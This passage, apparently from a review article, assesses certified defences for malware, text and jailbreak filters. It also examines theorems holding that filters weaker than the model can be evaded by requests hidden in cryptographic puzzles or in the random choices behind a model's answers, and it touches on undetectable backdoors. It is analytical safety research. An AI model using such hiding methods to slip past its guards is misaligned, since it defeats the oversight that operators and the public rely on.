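Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, apply the vote to a file's 2,381 extracted features instead of its bytes. They make 50 copies, each with a random fifth of the feature groups set to zero and some noise added to the rest. The certificate covers any edit that keeps the file's features within the certified set, but one edit can change many features at once, as Pierazzi's group showed, so the defender can't easily tell which edits are covered. With only 50 copies, even a unanimous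 vote shows, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that more than about 93% of all such copies would get the same verdict.

### Word changes and full rewordings

For text, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes words at a rate that depends on the text's length, because a long text can lose a larger share of its words and still be recognisable. The researchers tested the method on spam, unreliable news and two kinds of reviews. The average certificate ranged from less than one word to about 12, depending on the task and the version of the method, for texts that averaged between 134 and 270 words. Smoothing reduced accuracy on unaltered texts by between 0.3 and 13 percentage points.

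A paraphrase can easily change 100 words of a 200-word text. To certify that many changes, the method would have to delete more than 99.3% of the words, even if the classifier judged every copy correctly. Each copy would then keep one or two words on average, too few to judge almost any text by. A certificate for a dozen word changes therefore offers no protection against a full rewording.

The certified set also contains texts that should get a different decision. Huang and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" each differ from "He likes cat" by one word, so a sentiment classifier with a one-word certificate for "He likes cat" must get at least one of the other two wrong. Likewise, adding one word turns a request for a mustard recipe into a request for a mustard gas recipe, and a guard that correctly passes the first and blocks the second can't have a one-word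 certificate for either.

The amount of computation is another obstacle. The text study used 1,000 copies for each decision and another 4,000 for each certificate, and a guard that checks every exchange would need a great deal of computing power to do the same.

Researchers have also proposed weaker guarantees for systems built on language models. SmoothLLM runs the model on randomly altered copies of a prompt to try to disrupt any jailbreak. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) gives a certificate for SmoothLLM that assumes changing at least k characters of an attack string disables the attack with probability at least 1 − ε. The operator has to estimate ε from known attacks, so the guarantee fails if a new attack survives such changes more often.

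*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) instead certifies an average, the share of attacks that a guard misses. Its method searches for instructions that make a general language model act as a guard and keep this share within a limit. The selected instructions stayed within the limit on new examples from four datasets. Like any miss rate measured on a sample, the limit may not hold once attackers adapt, so the paper treats its certificate as one layer of defence, not a replacement for monitoring.

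### Looking for unsafe points inside a guard

In *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026), Kezins, Ekka and colleagues tried to avoid counting edits by defining harm as a region in the space of a classifier's last activations, where texts with similar meanings tend to lie close together. They ran 10,000 known harmful examples through a classifier and drew a box around the resulting points, or several boxes around clusters of them, rotating the boxes for a tighter fit.

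Like the simplest probes, these classifiers compute a score w · x + b from the activations x. If the box lets the i-th activation range from lᵢ to uᵢ, the lowest score anywhere in it is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If that score is above the threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, building on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each with one box and with several boxes, at two thresholds. The stricter threshold was low enough to catch all 100 harmful examples in a separate test. Every configuration contained at least one unsafe point, which is a point in the harmful region that scores too low for the classifier to block.

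An unsafe point may not correspond to any real text. For example, an invented classifier with two activations computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and has a threshold of 0. It blocks two harmful texts at (1, 0) and (3, 3), which score 2 and 3. The smallest upright box around them also contains the corner (1, 3), which scores −1, so the classifier would miss it. The box is therefore unsafe, even though there may be no text that produces that corner. With thousands of activations, a box has far more corners, and most of it may contain no points from real text.

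The researchers can't turn an unsafe point back into text, so they checked the harmful examples they had used to draw the boxes. Some of these scored far below the thresholds. On a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, while the thresholds ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. Some unsafe points therefore correspond to real texts. But a box drawn around all 10,000 examples is unsafe if the classifier misses even one of them, and an ordinary test would have found the same misses.

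A box can also enclose harmless texts that the classifier is right to pass. GPT-2's single box captured 83% of new harmful examples, but only 56% of the texts it captured were harmful. Llama's box captured only 23% of new harmful examples, so even if it had been proved safe, the proof would not have covered the other 77%.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful points and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. In the table, the last column follows from the accuracy figures they report for the separate test:

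| Classifier | Threshold | Estimated share of harm caught | Harmless examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 6 of 100 |
| | 0.13 (stricter) | 100% | 59 of 100 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 25 of 100 |
| | 0.15 (stricter) | 98% | 83 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 (both) | 80% | 3 of 100 |

BERT's perfect result came from a threshold at which it blocked most harmless texts. At its usual threshold, BERT caught 86 of the 100 harmful examples in the test, and Llama caught all 100. The estimates also depend on how well the distributions fit. A count of how many of the 10,000 examples each classifier missed would be easier to interpret.

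Kezins and colleagues analyze only the last step of each classifier. They cover only toxicity and don't include any company's production guard. A proof about the whole path from text to decision would have to establish which activations real texts can produce, and they leave that question open.

### Prompt filters that must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, July 2025) proves that some language models can't be guarded by a fast filter that reads only the prompt.

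The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that someone can make quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known kind, from 1996, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n. The puzzle's maker knows the two prime factors of n and can use them to compute the answer quickly. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do the squarings one at a time. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists, but decades of experience support the assumption.

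In general terms, the theorem says that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that

- the harmful prompts get the model to produce harmful answers, and
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell them from the innocent ones.

The filter must also let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

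The proof relies on the random numbers that a program uses to make choices when it writes prompts. An attacker's program replaces these numbers with a puzzle whose solution reveals a harmful request. The puzzle looks random, so the prompts look like those from an innocent program. The model in the proof is built to recover the puzzle from the prompt, solve it and answer the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't detect that the prompt contains one.

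Here, "much faster" means that if the model's running time is on the order of t, the filter's running time grows more slowly than tᵉ, for some power e between 0 and 1. If e were one half, making the model 100 times slower would allow the filter less than 10 times as much time in the long run. The formal theorem doesn't cover a guard that always uses a tenth of the model's computation, because a tenth of t eventually exceeds tᵉ for any e below 1. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem, reporting that any safety system with fewer computational resources than the model will always have vulnerabilities.

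Two companion theorems cover more powerful prompt filters, but the attacker must share a secret key with the model or use the model's public key. Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. It applies if the hidden request can survive the rewriting, as some watermarks in AI-written text are meant to survive editing.

### Filters that read the answer

In the main theorem, the model answers the hidden request in plain language. A guard that also reads the answer, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, could therefore still catch it. Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters covers this case, even when the filter uses more computation than the model.

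Ball and colleagues start with any language model and construct a second one, along with a new measure of harm. The second model hides harmful content in the random choices behind its answers, so that no efficient filter can tell these answers from the first model's. The measure of harm can recover the content because it is allowed to run for much longer than either the model or the filter. The researchers think of this measure as the outside world, where the consequences of an answer eventually become clear.

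They acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of the difficult case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of clients. By contrast, an expert can recognise the danger in a clear set of instructions for making a weapon without waiting for the consequences. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the theorem and clarifies its scope. The proof constructs both a new model and a new definition of harm, so it doesn't show that output filters must fail for the harms that companies already define in their rules.

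### Do the theorems apply to real guards?

Both theorems show that certain models exist. They don't show that Claude, Gemini or any other commercial model is one of them, or how often real guards fail. The only evidence on those two questions still comes from the bounty programmes and other tests.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues reply in the revised version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026) that one such model is enough to rule out a universal filter. An outside body that imposes a filter without seeing a model's internals needs one that works for every model. This is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but it has less force for a company that guards its own model, because the company needs a filter for that model only and can examine how the model works.

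They also argue from the history of cryptography, where weaknesses that first looked contrived have later caused serious damage. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed purely theoretical until a thief used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. It would therefore be unwise to dismiss a weakness because it looks artificial. But people remember the weaknesses that became real, so we can't infer from this example how often that happens.

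They also reply that real models already behave in unexpected ways, such as following their safety training in some situations but not in others. They accept that these findings don't match the models in their proofs. The findings make hidden modes of behavior more plausible, but a model that changes its behavior during training is still very different from one that solves a cryptographic puzzle to find its instructions.

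The theorems give reason to be wary of prompt filters that are much smaller than the models they protect. Whatever the exact gap in the theorem, a model that can do more computation than its guard may be able to interpret requests that the guard can't. Ball and colleagues note that the latest version of Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial models.

### Does access to the model's internals help?

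The theorems concern filters that can query the model during development but don't have its weights when in use. Greg Gluch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that they began by asking whether anyone could align a model from outside without understanding how it works internally. The magazine describes their answer as a resounding no. In the 2026 paper, Ball and colleagues conclude that government auditors should have access to internals such as the weights.

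A probe has some of this access, because it reads the guarded model's activations. The proof about prompt filters assumes that the filter has too little time to solve the puzzle. If the model solves the puzzle, the hidden request may appear somewhere in its activations, where a probe could read it without solving the puzzle itself. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a successful probe, even one that uses very little computation.

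It doesn't show that a probe would succeed either. The probe has to read the activations after the model has solved the puzzle and recognise the request in whatever form the model represents it. Google DeepMind's probes often failed to recognise disguised attacks. Even full access to a model may not be enough to find a deliberately hidden mode. According to SoS-VO's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, a summary on a security research site, computer scientists have shown how to plant backdoors that are as hard to detect as modern encryption is to break, though mostly in relatively simple models.
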